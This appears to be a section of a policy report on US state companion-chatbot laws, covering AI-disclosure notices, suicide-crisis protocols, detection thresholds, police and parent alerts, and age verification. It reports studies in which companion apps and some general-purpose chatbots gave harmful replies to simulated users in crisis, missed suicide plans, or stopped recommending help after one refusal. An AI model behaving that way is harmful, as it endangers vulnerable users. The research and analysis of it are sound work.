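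The average effect in such a trial could be misleading. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between companion use and well-being was most positive among the loneliest. It also cites work linking intensive use and weak human support to lower well-being. If lonely users have the most to gain and the most to lose from a companion, a reminder might help some and hurt others while the average effect was near zero.

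Timing is a more practical problem. Laestadius wants to know when operators should pause reminders, for instance while a user is in distress, but neither New York's nor Washington's notice rule has an exception for that. Both set a maximum gap between notices, so an operator can send one early, while the user is calm, but can't delay one past the limit. A three-hour gap leaves plenty of room to choose the moment, but Washington's one-hour gap for minors leaves much less. Wording is easier to fix because the statutes specify only the basic message. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers who rely too much on companions, recommends warm replies that stay honest about the system's non-human nature, and operators could write their notices the same way.

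A ban on chatbots claiming to be human avoids most of these difficulties. It requires no interruption, and it matters most when a user asks because they want to know. A company shouldn't let its product mislead customers about what it is, whether or not the ban affects their attachment to it. The case for notices on a timer, by contrast, depends on their effects, which remain unknown.

Washington and Oregon may soon provide some evidence. From 1 January 2027, operators will have to give minors a notice every hour in Washington and every three hours in Oregon, and researchers could compare long sessions in the two states. The comparison would fail if operators adopted Washington's interval everywhere, which is easier than using a different one for each state.

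## Detecting suicidal users and referring them to help

All twelve companion laws require a crisis protocol. As of December 2026, this requirement is in force in New York, California and Hawaii. It takes effect in Colorado, Oregon and Washington on 1 January 2027, and in the other states later that year. Tobey and colleagues note that legislatures usually made the protocol a condition of offering the chatbot. California, for example, bars a companion chatbot from "engaging with users" unless its operator maintains a protocol.

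### From the message to the reply

A user might tell a companion chatbot that everyone would be better off without him. An operator can detect messages like this with a classifier, a model that scores how likely each message is to express suicidal thoughts. If the score passes a threshold, the user gets a crisis referral. Staff may then read the conversation, and the operator may contact a parent or the police. The operator later reports how many referrals it made.

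The statutes describe the trigger briefly. California's covers a user who "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm" (ideation means thoughts of suicide). The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) adds intent. It is unclear under either law whether the remark above counts, since it never mentions death. Several states also cover other crises, such as threats of violence to others. Washington's protocol must identify eating disorders, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

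California and Oregon both require "evidence-based methods" for recognizing suicidal thoughts, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that California's law doesn't specify what qualifies. Draft rules from the Colorado Department of Law do specify this, requiring that research has validated the method and tested its sensitivity (the share of at-risk users it flags) and specificity (the share of other users it correctly doesn't flag). The definition sets no minimum for either.

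Colorado's examples of acceptable methods include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and a question from a common depression questionnaire. Both rely on asking a patient set questions, so they suit a chatbot that asks those questions. A classifier instead scores remarks that people make in passing, so good evidence for the questionnaire doesn't show that the classifier works. An operator would have to test the classifier separately, perhaps by comparing its results with the questionnaire's.

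Neither California's nor Oregon's statute sets a threshold for detecting suicidal users, but both are more specific about the reply. California requires a notification that refers the user to crisis services, including a hotline or text line. Oregon requires contact details and a link for the national 988 lifeline, or for a youth peer-support line if the operator identifies the user as under 25.

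Both states also restrict what else the chatbot may tell the user. Oregon's protocol must prevent content that "encourages" suicide or self-harm. California's must prevent "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", which Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* takes to mean content "related to" those subjects. On that reading, a chatbot that asked the user directly whether he was thinking of suicide might breach the protocol. Yet Nepal and colleagues note that Question, Persuade, Refer, a suicide-prevention course for laypeople, teaches people to ask that question. A court would probably accept a question meant to help, but a cautious operator might still have its chatbot give the hotline number and change the subject.

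Neither statute requires a person to read the conversation or the operator to tell anyone about it. A fully automatic system can therefore comply in California, even if it sends the same message every time.

### What must happen if the crisis continues

The states differ most on what follows the first referral.

| State | In force in December 2026? | Evidence-based method? | Duty after the first referral |
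|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Yes | None specified |
| Hawaii | Yes | Yes | None reported by Tobey and colleagues |
| Oregon | No, from January 2027 | Yes | "Additional intervention" if the user continues to express suicidal or self-harm thoughts |
| Colorado | No, from January 2027 | Yes, defined in draft rules | Escalation for repeated or severe crisis indicators |
| Georgia | No, from 2027 | None reported by Tobey and colleagues | Escalation for repeated or severe crisis indicators |

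Tobey and colleagues say that only Oregon's and Hawaii's laws refer even indirectly to clinical practice. Hawaii's does so by requiring evidence-based measurement, but California's law uses the same phrase, so Hawaii's adds little on this point.

Oregon's law goes further by requiring operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to choose the additional intervention. The act doesn't list acceptable interventions or name the experts an operator should consult. Operators can therefore adapt as clinical practice improves, but they won't know whether their choice was good enough until someone challenges it.

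Under Colorado's draft rules, escalation applies when crisis indicators are "repeated", meaning they recur throughout a user's interactions, or "severe", meaning an evidence-based method shows a heightened level of risk. A single message can therefore trigger escalation. But an operator has to keep some record of a user's earlier crises, which is highly sensitive personal data, to recognize repetition across sessions.

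### Why thresholds are hard

Few users are suicidal at any one time, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag users who are not. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

If 1,500 of one million users are at risk, a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would correctly flag 1,425 of them and miss 75. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only about one in eight of the people flagged would be at risk.

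OpenAI's 0.15% figure is uncertain because the company had to detect these conversations to count them. If the true rate were twice as high, the same detector would still be wrong about more than three-quarters of the people it flagged.

An operator can adjust the threshold, but with a given detector, reducing one kind of error increases the other. The table shows three possible settings for the same million users, with assumed accuracy figures.

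| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | At-risk users flagged | At-risk users missed | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 95% | 1,485 | 15 | 49,925 | 3% |
| Middle | 95% | 99% | 1,425 | 75 | 9,985 | 12% |
| High | 80% | 99.9% | 1,200 | 300 | 999 | 55% |

The problem gets worse if the detector scores messages one at a time. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Real errors probably cluster, so a user who is grieving or writing a bleak novel might see the hotline number repeatedly while most people never see it.

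The right threshold depends on what happens to the people flagged. An unnecessary hotline number usually irritates a user only briefly, which favors a low threshold for referrals. But Nepal and colleagues cite work arguing that chatbots become less clinically helpful when they insert crisis resources where they don't belong. The low setting flagged 51,410 conversations, which staff would struggle to read, and sending the police to everyone flagged would be indefensible.

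A sensible protocol would have several thresholds, with a low one for referrals, a higher one for staff review and the highest for contacting anyone else. Colorado and Georgia move toward this by treating severe or repeated indicators differently. California's law has a single trigger. It also lets injured users claim at least $1,000 per violation but has no penalty for unnecessary referrals, so operators have good reason to set the threshold low.

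### When the user refuses

Nepal and colleagues' experiment, introduced earlier, tested what chatbots do after they make the referral that the laws require. Clinicians on the team wrote 15 opening messages, adapted from the Columbia scale, at three levels of severity: a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, and some intent to act. The simulated user refused outside help each time the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times, then changed the subject to medieval history for ten lines.

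All 2,550 conversations included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. Nearly all of these first referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. California requires roughly this of companion chatbots, and these general-purpose models did it without special instructions.

The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the first refusal. Nepal and colleagues measured persistence as the number of refusals, out of ten, after which a chatbot still recommended help. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average, 9.94, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest, 0.01. In at least half of their conversations, eight of the 17 chatbots no longer recommended help once the user had refused it the first time. Of all conversations, 27.4% still included a referral after the tenth refusal.

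The study compared two successive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in all five. The largest declines were in OpenAI's two model lines, where average persistence fell by about half. The study can't show why persistence declined, but the results mean that a regulator shouldn't assume a new model handles these conversations at least as well as the one it replaces.

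How long a model keeps recommending help is a poor measure of good care on its own. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help the longest but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also persistent, asked in 90.7%. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. A user who has already declined a hotline twice may benefit more from being asked about their safety than from another referral.

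Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 173 (2%) asked why the user was refusing it. Suicide-prevention courses teach laypeople to ask what barriers a person faces and help solve them. Repeating a hotline number doesn't address the concerns of a user who fears the cost of help or has had a bad experience with a hotline.

The chatbots responded to severity, though mostly later in the conversation. When the user had expressed intent to act rather than a passive wish to be dead, the chatbots kept recommending help through only 1.26 more of the user's refusals on average (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.46). But the odds that they would bring up outside help again after the change of subject were about ten times as high.

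Nepal and colleagues write that current laws do not specify how a chatbot should respond when a user refuses a referral. Oregon's law will come closest, but its extra duty applies only to a user who "continues to express" suicidal or self-harm thoughts or intent. The scripted refusals, such as "you're the only one I can actually talk to", don't express such thoughts or intent. Read literally, Oregon's law would therefore require nothing further from any of these chatbots after the first referral. Colorado's escalation duty would probably apply to the conversations that opened with the user expressing intent, because that indicates severe risk.

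The experiment has several limits. The simulated user refused in the same words every time, while real people hesitate, explain themselves or change their minds. The researchers reached the models through a developer interface, without the instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, so the ChatGPT app may behave differently from the model behind it. Language models judged the replies, and a human rater who checked 100 of them agreed with the main coding model on 90.9% of judgments. All the conversations were in English, and none of the chatbots was a companion app. No one yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

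### Companion apps compared with general-purpose chatbots

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested companion apps in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. Most of the team works at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. In their evaluation, MIRROR-Eval, a language model played six people in crisis, including teenagers and an elderly widow. It played each person at two stages, one with suicidal thoughts and one with an active plan.

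The team collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each through the products' public interfaces. The companion apps were Replika and Character.AI, and the team tested three characters on Character.AI: a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader". The general-purpose chatbots were Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A second language model, GPT-5.4, marked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behavior and seven kinds of protective behavior.

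The companion apps scored 5.4% on crisis-referral coverage, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. The companion apps also averaged 15.1 harmful behaviors per conversation, while the general-purpose chatbots averaged 5.0. However, the general-purpose chatbots differed widely from one another in the share of conversations with at least five harmful behaviors.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviors |
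|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok's result matters most for the laws because it shows that accurate detection, which the rules on evidence-based methods are meant to secure, doesn't guarantee a safe reply. Grok's overall recognition rate was 85%, but it behaved about as harmfully as the companion apps.

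The companion apps also had trouble detecting suicide risk, especially when the risk was greatest. Character.AI's characters fully recognized the risk in 62% to 88% of cases when the simulated user had suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% when the user was planning to act. Replies that took the place of professional care became nearly three times as common across the companion apps. In contrast, the share of GPT-5.5 conversations containing five or more harmful behaviors fell from 23.3% to 10.0%.

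These numbers depend heavily on GPT-5.4, the model that did the marking. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviors, but that doesn't show how accurately GPT-5.4 applied them. Its maker, OpenAI, also makes one of the tested products. One reply could count as several harmful behaviors, which inflates the totals. The simulated users' speech and circumstances reflected Singapore, so apps developed mainly for Americans may have misread some of them. The evaluation also covered only two companion companies. These problems cast doubt on the exact figures, but they probably can't explain a difference as large as the one between 5.4% and 82.9%.

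Liao and colleagues ran their tests months after California's law took effect, but the results don't show that either companion company broke it. An operator can show a referral only to California users, and can display it outside the chatbot's replies, where a study of those replies could miss it. Together, the two experiments suggest that a basic referral duty would change little at the leading general-purpose chatbots but could change a lot at companion apps.

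### Whether people follow referrals

The evidence on whether referrals lead people to get help comes from settings other than chatbots, and it isn't encouraging. Nepal and colleagues report that when people search online about suicide and see crisis-line information, only a minority call. Many people who leave emergency care after a suicidal crisis don't attend their follow-up appointments. Programs that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes toward it but, on average, haven't made them more likely to seek it. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be less willing to accept help, which researchers call help negation.

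Referrals are still worth making, because they take little effort and some people do call. But refusal is common, so a protocol should plan for it. Even if ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help as often as OpenAI says, we can't tell from that whether any of those referrals had a chance of working.

Chatbot users might respond better to a hotline number than people who see one above their search results, because it comes up in the middle of a conversation, or they might respond worse, because they already have something to talk to. Operators could begin to find out by counting how many users follow the link that Oregon requires, although the state's law doesn't require the count. The count would miss people who dial the number themselves and wouldn't show whether the call helped.

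### Telling parents or the police

If users ignore referrals, an operator could contact someone on their behalf. Neither SB 243 nor Oregon's act requires this, though China's draft rules include a duty to intervene (see "National rules outside the United States"). The US Stored Communications Act permits communications providers to disclose messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Whether this law applies directly to chatbot companies is unsettled.

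*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examines 27 public documents from six US companies to see when the companies might report users to the authorities without being asked. Only OpenAI limited police referrals to risks to other people. In August 2025 it said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement". The documents from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI don't rule out sending such cases to the police.

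OpenAI's position is less firm than it looks, because its privacy policy reserves a right to share information with governments for the safety of users, and the company hasn't said which document takes precedence. The study covers only published policies, so it can't show how often any of the six companies contacts the police, or about whom.

The cases that have drawn attention to these policies involved violence toward others. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but didn't notify the police. The following February, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for referral more flexible. In September 2026 police in Florida arrested a woman after Anthropic alerted the authorities that she had told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office. Companies are under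 pressure to report more users since Tumbler Ridge, and users can see from the Florida arrest that the police may learn what they type to a chatbot.

The argument for calling the police about a suicidal user is that the person may die within the hour and a hotline number may not be enough. Cheon and colleagues recommend crisis support or emergency services instead of the police. They note that suicide isn't a crime in most jurisdictions and that fear of coercive intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. They also cite a warning that automated suicide detection on social media could lead to confrontations with the police or needless involuntary hospitalization.

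The high rate of false alarms strengthens their case. At the middle threshold in the table above, about seven of every eight people flagged would not be at risk. Staff could filter out many of these errors before anyone made a call, but only by reading thousands of private conversations, mostly from people in no danger.

It is less certain that police referrals would make chatbot users confide less. Cheon and colleagues rely partly on studies of government surveillance, such as one showing that views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden's revelations, but reading about a sensitive subject isn't the same as asking for help with it. Still, most of the young people in McBain's survey who took such problems to a chatbot had told nobody. A policy of calling the police could stop some of them from disclosing their problems at all, which would remove the chance to refer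 them to help.

Parents have a stronger claim to know than the police do, at least about a younger child. They can stay with the child and arrange care. Adults can also miss a lot without an alert, as in the Setzer case, where his therapist didn't know about the app. But a teenager who expects an alert may say less or switch to another chatbot, and some are in distress because of problems at home. OpenAI and Meta both have procedures for alerting people other than the police, and specify which conversations these cover and who reviews them. Between them, the people and services they may alert include guardians, crisis services and a contact the user has chosen. Letting users choose the contact avoids some of these problems, but only if they do so before a crisis.

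### What operators must publish

California operators must already publish details of their crisis protocols on their websites. From 1 July 2027 they must also send an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols, without any personal information. The first reports will cover 2026, so operators need to have counted referrals since January of that year.

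Oregon operators will post reports by 31 December each year, with the number of referrals from "the calendar year preceding the report". Taken literally, that wording means a report posted in December 2027 would cover 2026, before the law took effect, so the first useful Oregon figures may not appear until 2028. Colorado operators will report to the state's Department of Law from July 2027, and the department must publish the reports, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026).

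A count of referrals is hard to interpret. In the example above, an operator with a million users would report 11,410 referrals at the middle threshold and 51,410 at the low one, assuming one referral per person flagged, even though the number of people at risk would be the same. Neither California nor Oregon requires operators to report how many users they have, so a large count could also result from having many users. Someone who grows more isolated over months without mentioning suicide may never appear in the count (see "Which harms the laws reach and which they miss").

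California came close to requiring better evidence. According to a California Legislature committee analysis, the July 2025 version of SB 243 would have made operators report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. It would also have required regular independent audits, with a public summary of the results. Auditors could have checked how many at-risk users a detector missed, which can't be determined from an operator's own count of referrals. The final law dropped both counts and the audits.

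Colorado could still obtain some of this information. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* quotes a provision of the state's law that lets the attorney general require further metrics on "the efficacy and reliability of implemented safeguards". These could include a detector's sensitivity and specificity, or the share of users who follow a crisis link. Operators may resist, since the Colorado General Assembly's summary notes that the law doesn't require them to disclose confidential information. The Colorado Department of Law also wants to keep the reports from being "overly burdensome", according to its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). Error rates would be worth some extra burden, because without them neither the state nor the public can tell an accurate detector from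 one that flags almost everyone.

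## Finding out which users are children

Ten of the twelve companion laws that Tobey and colleagues compared give minors extra protection, and New York added its own in October 2026. Those protections (see "Features and content barred for minors") help only if the operator recognizes that a user is a minor. The laws differ on how much the operator must do to find out. As of December 2026, rules of this kind are in force only in California and Hawaii.

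### What triggers the duties

Suppose a 15-year-old enters a false birth year when she signs up for a companion app, then complains for weeks about her ninth-grade teacher.

Under an actual knowledge standard, such as the one in California's SB 243, an operator has no extra duties to a child until it knows that the user is a minor. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that what an operator "knows" may depend on what information it collects, which gives operators a reason not to ask about age. If a child enters a false birth year, the operator could argue that this was all it knew.

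A "reason to know" standard makes that argument harder to make. Chatbot operators often have good reason to know, because users tell the chatbot about their daily lives. It is less clear whether a company has reason to know something that only its model has processed.

Colorado and Georgia will require operators to estimate users' ages by "commercially reasonable" methods. According to Tobey and colleagues, Georgia will require this only where it is proportionate to the risk that users could access features that generate sexually explicit content.

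The strictest laws require operators to treat every user as a child until they establish that the user is an adult. Under these laws, the student would get the children's version from her first message, unless an age check wrongly classified her as an adult.

| Trigger | Laws | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | California (SB 243) | Yes, apparently until January 2027 |
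| Knowledge or reason to know | Oregon, and most of Connecticut, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Washington | Hawaii only |
| Duty to estimate age | Colorado, Georgia | No, from 2027 |
| Child until shown otherwise | New York (2026 law) | No, from January 2027 |
| Child until shown otherwise | California (Adam's Law) | No, age duty from January 2027 and protections from July |
| No special rules for minors | New York (2025 law), Rhode Island | New York only |

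Tobey and colleagues say that "most" of the laws use the reason-to-know standard but don't say which, so one or two of the states in that row may require actual knowledge instead.

Adam's Law lets an operator give every user the children's protections, which might avoid the need for age checks, but this is hardly practical for a companion app. Under the text on GovBuddy, the default settings, which include a two-hour daily limit and no persistent memory, stay locked unless the operator has "actual knowledge the user is not a child". Few adults would pay for a companion that keeps no memory of past conversations. An operator can also exclude children altogether, which spares it most of the law's other duties, but it still has to work out which users are children.

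### How operators can check

**Documents.** The user photographs an identity document, and software compares the picture on it with a live photo or video of the user, to stop teenagers from using a parent's card. The checker learns the user's exact date of birth, but also their name and often their address. This method excludes people who have no identity document.

**Facial estimation** uses a model trained on faces of known age to guess a user's age from a selfie. It is least useful near the legal cutoff of 18, because 17- and 18-year-olds look much the same. An operator can let fewer minors through by requiring an estimated age of at least 21, but then more young adults fail the check.

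**Behavioral prediction.** The operator infers age from data it already has, such as payment details and the topics a user discusses. Users don't have to do anything, but gathering evidence takes time, and software has to search private conversations for it. Some companies have built their own systems (see "How companies have responded").

**A signal from the device.** California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account. When the user downloads and launches an app, the developer must request a signal that gives the user's age bracket. Eichen and Leong list four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. Adam's Law makes this signal the main method of determining age for companion chatbots in California from 2027.

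The law treats a developer that receives the signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal, according to *AB 2023 (Wicks)*, a bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. But the signal can only be as accurate as the age someone entered during setup, so a child using her father's old tablet may appear to every app as an adult.

### Why browsers are the hard case

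Websites aren't downloaded or launched like apps, so their operators have no such point at which to request the signal. If an operator can't get an age from the signal, Adam's Law applies a standard from California's 2024 social media law, under which the operator must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". In May 2026, the state's attorney general proposed regulations on what that means and was due to finalize them by the end of the year. Eichen and Leong report that the proposed regulations accept facial analysis, government identification and some cryptographic methods, but not a user's own statement of age.

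The same chatbot may therefore have much stricter age checks in a browser than in its app. The app lets an adult in based on the age entered when her phone was set up, while the website may require her to scan her face. A teenager who is registered as an adult on her phone would get through more easily in the app.

The signal counts across all of an app's "points of access", so an operator that received it through the app already knows the age range of anyone who later logs in to the same account on the web. Age is harder to establish for people who never install the app or don't log in. If a visitor has no account, the operator can't link them to an earlier age check, and few people would scan their face for every visit. The simplest solution is to give anonymous visitors the children's version, which Adam's Law allows.

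### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's statute doesn't explain which methods are commercially reasonable. The Colorado Department of Law tried to settle this in its August 2026 draft. Any acceptable method would have to meet nine conditions, including these:

- The operator collects only the data it needs, uses it for nothing else and deletes it after the minimum time required for compliance.
- Government identification is never the only method on offer.
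- The method is "reasonably effective" at identifying minors, and tests show accuracy in line with industry standards.
- The operator uses signals from devices and app stores, but does not willfully disregard reliable evidence that contradicts them.
- The operator re-assesses a user's age as new evidence appears, including evidence from conversations.
- The operator does not rely solely on users' own statements, its terms of service or payment methods that minors can use.

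The draft lists several qualifying methods, including matching a scanned identity document to a live photo and assessing the digital footprint linked to a verified email address. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets users show whether they are minors without revealing anything else about themselves.

An operator could not conclude from an inconclusive check that a user is an adult. This brings Colorado close to the strictest group of laws, although its statute refers only to estimating age.

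The draft also addresses whether a company is responsible for what its model has processed. To decide whether an operator willfully disregarded clear evidence that a user was a minor, the department would consider whether the operator failed to act on signals in the user's messages, such as "recurring discussion of grade-level and high-school situations". The 15-year-old's complaints about her teacher fit that description. The department would also count design tricks against an operator, such as a form that automatically fills in an adult's birth date.

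These details may have changed, because the department issued a revised draft on 6 October. The revision kept the start date of 1 January 2027, and the department promised to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that the promise doesn't bind the department later and asks for at least twelve months to comply. The request has some force, since operators would have to build or buy an age check within weeks of seeing the final rules, although they have known since May that they would need one.

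### New York's checks and deletion rule

From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows an operator in New York to offer "unsafe AI companion features" only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used a permitted method to determine this. The law defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18.

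A duty to check users' ages and an actual knowledge test can work together. The duty stops an operator from staying ignorant of users' ages, and the test protects the operator when a proper check wrongly passes a minor. That protection ends if the minor later tells the operator that she is 15. The Business Council of New York State, in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, argued against an earlier version that the two standards conflict, because an actual knowledge test normally means operators don't have to check anyone.

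New York's existing age verification rules determine which methods operators may use. Where those rules are not yet in effect, the chatbot law sets its own minimum. Operators may accept a user's word only if the user claims to be a minor. They must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that one method must work without identification, but the "or" in the statute makes the rule looser. An operator could require identification from everyone if one method kept the user's name from the operator. New Yorkers without identification would then be unable to prove they are adults. Colorado's draft would not allow this.

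Operators must delete the information they collect for the check "immediately after an attempt" to determine age, unless another law requires them to keep it. If "information" includes the result, the operator would have to check the same person again on every visit and could never show a regulator that it had done so. The more sensible reading is that operators must delete the selfie or scan but may keep a bare record that the user passed. The attorney general can issue rules on deletion and should clarify whether operators may keep that record.

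### What the errors add up to

Suppose an app has a million users, of whom 10% are minors, and its age estimator catches 90% of minors but wrongly flags 10% of adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and miss 10,000. It would also flag 90,000 adults, so half the users it flagged would be adults.

The result depends heavily on who uses the app. The table keeps the same invented accuracy and changes only the share of minors.

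| Minors among a million users | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults' share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18,000 | 2,000 | 98,000 | 84% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 50% |
| 30% | 270,000 | 30,000 | 70,000 | 21% |

Most of the users flagged as minors on an app for adults would be adults, who would be inconvenienced by the mistake. An app popular with teenagers would be right about most of the users it flagged, but it would miss more minors.

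Facial estimation's mistakes would also cluster around the age of 18. Most of the minors it missed would probably be 16 or 17, and most of the adults it wrongly flagged would be in their late teens or early twenties. Pew found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as adults overall to use chatbots for emotional support, so the wrongly flagged adults may include many who would most mind losing a companion's memory.

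Operators can let flagged adults appeal by showing a document. In the 10% example, at most 90,000 adults would need to show one, compared with 900,000 if the operator demanded documents from everyone. But the operator would not ask the 10,000 missed minors for documents. Colorado's re-assessment rule could catch some of them later, but each new assessment could also flag more adults by mistake.

New York's law, Adam's Law and Colorado's August draft set no maximum error rate. Colorado's comparison with industry standards would do little if the whole industry were inaccurate, and the draft doesn't require anyone independent of the operator and its supplier to run the tests.

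### Privacy and access

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a technology think tank paper, opposes age checks for all users because they force chatbots to collect more personal information. Companion apps already store conversations far more intimate than a birth date, but many users never give their real name. An identity document would link that name to everything they had said, which matters a lot to someone discussing their sexuality or an abusive partner. Zero-knowledge proofs and New York's anonymous route are meant to prevent this link, but someone still has to verify the user's age first.

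Deletion rules protect privacy less when operators estimate age from users' behavior. Under Colorado's draft, operators should collect as little data as possible for age checks, but they should also look for signs in messages that a user is a child. Operators already have to scan messages for talk of suicide, and scanning for age extends this intrusion to ordinary remarks about school and family.

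Ambrose would instead have parents set a "child flag" on a device, which apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check. Adults would reveal nothing, and because websites would receive the flag too, it would solve much of the browser problem. But a device without a flag would look like an adult's, so children whose parents never set one would get no protection, and their parents may well be the ones who know least about what their children do online. Ambrose's proposal and the strictest state laws differ mainly over who should bear the burden when nobody has supplied an age.

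Other critics object to how the laws treat children once a check identifies them. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) complained that New York's bill treated a 16-year-old researching a school project like a 7-year-old playing games, and proposed covering only children under 13. That would have left out Sewell Setzer, who was 14, and Adam Raine, who was 16. It would be better to vary the rules by age, which California's four age brackets make possible. Adam's Law does this only slightly, for instance by letting parents disable access entirely for children under 16, and New York's law doesn't do it at all.

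The Business Council was concerned that adults would have to pass an age check to use standard AI functions. Under New York's law, adults who refuse the check can still use a chatbot without the restricted features. Whether a state may require adults to prove their age to use those features is a constitutional question (see "Congress, preemption and free speech").

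## Features and content barred for minors

The state laws limit what a chatbot may do once its operator knows that a user is a child or can't show that the user is an adult. Some rules block content, such as sexual material and encouragement of self-harm. Others bar features that make a chatbot feel like a friend or partner. California's newest law adds protective default settings and independent audits, and a few measures keep children from using a product at all. As of December 2026, only California and Hawaii have protections for minors in force, and nearly everything described below takes effect in 2027.

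| Approach | Main examples | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking content | California's SB 243, on sexually explicit material | Yes, apparently until January 2027 |
| Barring relationship features | New York's 2026 law, Washington, Oregon, Connecticut | No, from January 2027 |
| Safe defaults and audits | California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) | No, defaults from July 2027 and first audits due by 2029 |
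| Barring the product | California's moratorium on AI chatbot toys | No, probably from January 2027 |

### Sexual content and self-harm

According to Eichen and Leong's summary, SB 243 requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Adam's Law deletes this rule along with SB 243's other duties toward known minors, and its own content rules don't start until July 2027. This leaves the same six-month gap for sexual content as for repeat notices, and the gap is more serious here. Few operators are likely to switch off their filters during that time, because Adam's Law leaves duties under other laws in place and they would risk a lawsuit.

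From July, operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from engaging a child in "obscene matter" or sexual abuse material, or depicting the child in either. Obscenity is a narrow legal category, so an explicit romantic scene might fall outside it. New York's 2026 law bars output that describes or facilitates "sexually explicit conduct", even if the output is not obscene.

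The California and New York laws both cover encouragement of self-harm, disordered eating and drug or alcohol use. New York's also covers output that "facilitates" them, which could include a neutral answer to a dangerous factual question. California's expressly protects age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, while New York's has no such exception.

The two states also treat mistakes differently. A California operator that tested its chatbot well can argue that it took reasonable measures, even if one reply went badly wrong. New York bars features that generate the listed output "at any point" in an interaction. A language model's replies vary, so no operator can rule out every bad one. An operator's best defense in New York would be to argue that a stray reply isn't a "design feature", the term the law uses.

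### New York's twelve features

State senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the New York bill with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul said that no company should offer children chatbots "pretending to be their friend or more" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*). The table compares the New York law's twelve "unsafe AI companion features" with the closest rules in Adam's Law.

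| New York bars a chatbot from | Closest rule in Adam's Law |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is human, alive or feels human emotions, even as a fictional character | No claims to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or acting as an authority figure | No romantic interest, and no claim to understand the child through a special relationship |
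| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals | None on opinions |
| Flattery or sycophancy | No excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context" |
| Raising the user's emotions unprompted | None |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before | Memory off by default, but a parent can turn it on |
| Deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | No claims to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion |
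| Any other companionship or deceptive feature that the attorney general names in regulations | None |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | No encouraging self-harm, disordered eating, or use of narcotics or alcohol |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | No discouraging the child from taking health or safety concerns to an adult, and no encouraging the child to hide use |
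| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | No discouraging breaks or urging frequent returns |
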